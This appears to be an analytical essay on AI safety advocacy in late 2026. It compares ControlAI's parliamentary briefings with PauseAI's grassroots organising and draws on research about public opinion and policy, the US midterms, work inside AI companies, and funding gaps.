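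The first obstacle was a lack of information, since most of these politicians knew very little about AI. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. An MP has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office had time to read about superintelligence. A 45-minute briefing gave the politicians the information they lacked, and cold emails with persistent reminders were often enough to arrange one.

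The objections García Martínez met also had little to do with voters. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous, and others thought regulation was hopeless because governments had failed to control social media. Politicians may be reluctant to admit they are worried about votes, so these objections don't disprove PauseAI's claim about cost. But a campaigner would answer them better with a good explanation than with a petition.

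ControlAI managed without marches, but it still needed trusted messengers and evidence of public opinion. García Martínez found that advisers who simply asserted an extinction risk then had to prove it. So the briefings began with the 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories, which politicians scanned for names they knew. The advisers also brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before releasing them. Politicians often asked to keep them. The poll and articles evidently served some of the purpose that PauseAI assigns to a constituency.

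García Martínez was right to count signatures rather than compliments, but the one-in-three figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and ControlAI began by approaching politicians who were already interested in AI. About 23 of the 70 signed. If the MPs among them were as willing to sign as the others, about eight of the 650 MPs signed.

### What did signing cost, and what followed?

ControlAI's list had since grown to more than 100 parliamentarians by December 2025, according to The Guardian's *Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems*. In September 2026, ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence in Britain and to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers signed, including 15 former ministers and a former head of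 the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. That is roughly one in 20 members of the two houses. Fewer signed than had asked for regulation, but a ban is a much bigger request.

Signing was probably a small political risk for most of the signatories. Members of the House of Lords never face an election, and four of the five signatories Stan names sit there. The former ministers had no government job to lose. Serving ministers, who have the most power to change policy, can't publicly support a bill that the government opposes. This pattern fits PauseAI's argument, because the support comes mainly from people who risk little by giving it.

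No law has followed. The letter supported the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. This procedure lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. Such bills queue behind others for debate on a few Fridays a year, and a single MP can block one that runs out of time, so they rarely become law without the government's help. The government had already called this bill the wrong approach. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes ministers who want Britain to lead on regulation but can't agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

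In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an even stronger bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Both men are prominent progressives whose supporters already distrust big technology companies, so the bill probably carried little political risk for them. It had almost no chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

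ControlAI can show that briefing lawmakers wins signatures and sponsors, but not yet that it gets laws passed. PauseAI, which has fewer politicians on its side, can't show that organising gets laws passed either.

In one case, a government acted without any visible demand from voters. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed da Rui and Fournes to the "Fable ban", a one-off American executive ban on an Anthropic model. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without a constituency. He argues more narrowly that their present incentives don't lead to a lasting international halt, and that a president can undo an executive action overnight. President Biden's executive order on AI was undone this way. Anthropic also announced a new version, Fable 5.2, in November, so the ban can't have held the model back for long.

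### Does public opinion move policy?

A famous study of whether the American government does what the public wants gives campaigners little encouragement. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared survey answers with the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted, it found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

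The details are somewhat encouraging for PauseAI. Mass-membership interest groups did have influence, although business groups had nearly twice as much. This fits da Rui and Fournes's view that private concern achieves little until somebody organises it. Average and wealthy Americans also agree on most subjects, which makes it hard to tell whose views count. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those.

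*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) was more optimistic. Across 30 studies, public opinion affected policy about three-quarters of the time, and more strongly on issues the public considered important. Burstein later argued that such estimates are too high, because researchers mostly study issues important enough for pollsters to ask about. Pollsters now ask about AI often, but few voters rank it among their top two issues. Campaigners would probably gain more by making AI a higher priority for people who already want it slowed down than by persuading those who don't.

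Experiments on legislators give better evidence of what causes them to act. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a random half of state legislators. Those who received the results voted more in line with their constituents' views. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) studied a Michigan campaign for an anti-bullying bill in which constituents phoned randomly chosen legislators. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

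The Michigan result supports PauseAI's claim that visible voters change what politicians do, while the New Mexico result suggests that a poll can sometimes replace a crowd. Both experiments studied state legislators on issues where no powerful industry had much to lose. A twelve-point shift could decide a close vote on AI, but it would not help a bill like Sobel's if the bill never reached a vote.

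Politicians may also fear blame for a disaster. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) argues that they particularly fear it if somebody warned them and they did nothing. If this is true, briefings and organising strengthen each other, because a politician who has attended a briefing can't later claim ignorance, and organised voters will remember the briefing if something goes wrong.

### The 2026 midterms

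The November 2026 US elections gave politicians new evidence about the electoral risk of regulating AI. By mid-October, Leading the Future, the AI industry's network of super PACs, was struggling and had received no new donations in the previous quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (International Business Times, 2026) describes researchers, technology workers and other individuals paying to support candidates of both parties who wanted stronger safeguards.

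The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the AI industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well, but that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

A campaign group can back many winning candidates without influencing anyone. If it backs 20 candidates who each have an 80% chance of winning, it should expect 16 victories even if its money has no effect. A group will also look effective if it happened to back more candidates from a party that swept the country that year. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare each candidate's result with what forecasters expected before the group started spending.

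The elections may still have made politicians more willing to support regulation. An industry super PAC doesn't have to defeat many candidates if the rest are afraid of it, but they have less reason to be afraid after it has done badly. This could have happened even if voters' concern about extinction played no part.

Congress may also act on other parts of the AI debate first. Candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The law firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general already sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Most state attorneys general are elected, and parents are an obvious group of voters for them. In Transformer's view, strong AI legislation has become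 much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

### Working inside institutions

Some people who worry about AI think neither public organising nor campaigning for a ban is the best use of their time. Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep AI systems under control. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris argues that moderates, meaning mainly people who work with AI company staff on limited improvements, find it easier to think clearly because their listeners know the subject and notice mistakes. Shlegeris thinks campaigners for radical change often become careless and repeat slogans because they mostly address politicians and members of the public who know little about AI, but adds that this isn't a strong reason to believe the moderates are right.

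Moderates can also make progress without new laws. According to Transformer, safety researchers inside the leading companies have won a significant share of computing power for work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. A company can agree to this faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, which could take years. Critics worry that companies use such work for "safetywashing", pointing to their safety research while they continue to build more dangerous systems.

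Campaigners reply that working closely with companies also distorts people's judgement, because it's hard to believe your friends are doing something terrible. Shlegeris agrees that moderates can become too friendly with the companies. Company staff may also be the wrong audience, however well informed they are, because they can't sign a treaty. Some activists do pay attention to details. For example, PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind was about the company's failure to keep a specific promise about testing. But a PauseAI volunteer who defended activists' thinking on these grounds also admitted that it was a struggle to have a real conversation with people at the companies.

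Which approach is better depends largely on what someone thinks safety requires. If cheap precautions inside companies would make superintelligence reasonably safe, moderates can achieve a lot, and a public fight might lose them their access. If every company has to stop, insiders can't make that happen. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. That claim is much more plausible if the goal is a treaty than if it is an extra round of testing.

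Some people can protest while others work with AI companies. Moderates are good at supplying the technical detail that laws need, and a company is more likely to offer concessions if it thinks the alternative is regulation. The harder question for each person is whether protesting outside a company's office would harm their work with its staff.

### Do the strategies compete for money?

Donors face a similar choice. The table shows how small PauseAI's spending is compared with other spending on AI campaigns. Fournes supplied the figure for the Future of Life Institute's total spending.

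| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| PauseAI's total spending from 2023 to mid-2026 | Under $600,000 |
| PauseAI's minimum budget to keep going | $300,000 a year |
| PauseAI's budget for planned growth | About $1 million a year |
| PauseAI's most ambitious budget | About $3.5 million a year |
| The Future of Life Institute's planned grants to online creators | $1.2 million a year |
| The Future of Life Institute's total spending in 2024 | $17 million |
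| Leading the Future's money at launch in 2025 | Over $100 million |

Da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that PauseAI had enough money to last until October. Fournes then announced a significant donation that would probably extend that to December. If the money ran out, PauseAI planned to rely on volunteers again. It did survive October. Its French chapter was planning the embassy march for November, and a week after that march was due, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally. But chapters raise their own money, and the Australian one has said it could carry on without the central body, so their activity is weak evidence of whether the central staff will still have jobs in 2027.

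Other groups that organise the public also seem to be short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wrote on 25 November that they were very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and needed money within weeks. Gates warned that groups always short of money stop attempting anything ambitious. Gates founded Humans in Control, one of these groups, so isn't a neutral judge, but the gap in spending is real.

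The strategies compete most directly for money from the Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, online creators and the training of clergy. Its planned spending on creators is about six times PauseAI's average yearly budget so far. PauseAI's minimum budget for a year would fund the creator programme for three months. The difference may be justified because a video can reach a million people within a week, much faster than a new chapter could. But PauseAI's volunteers can go on to meet their MPs, while most people who watch a video won't.

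Money for candidates is partly separate from money for organisers, because American charities can't legally spend on elections. But the individuals who gave tens of millions of dollars to pro-safety candidates could have given some of it to organisers. Da Rui and Fournes list taking money from more valuable work as one way PauseAI could do harm, and they hope to attract donors who wouldn't otherwise give to AI safety. PauseAI US may have an unusual advantage in attracting donors because it condemns working at Anthropic. One potential donor was looking for causes that Anthropic's newly rich employees were unlikely to fund, and thought PauseAI US would probably be one.

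Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. He runs the organisation that would receive the money, so a funder might want better evidence. The funder could pay for briefings for about 260 MPs. In a randomly chosen half of their constituencies, it could also pay organisers to find a handful of residents who would write to their MP and ask for a meeting. If a third of MPs backed the campaign after a briefing alone, and half did so when they had also heard from constituents, groups of about 130 would probably be enough to detect the difference. PauseAI UK doesn't have the 20 volunteers per constituency it wants, but five letters could still stand out, because many MPs' offices have never received one about AI.
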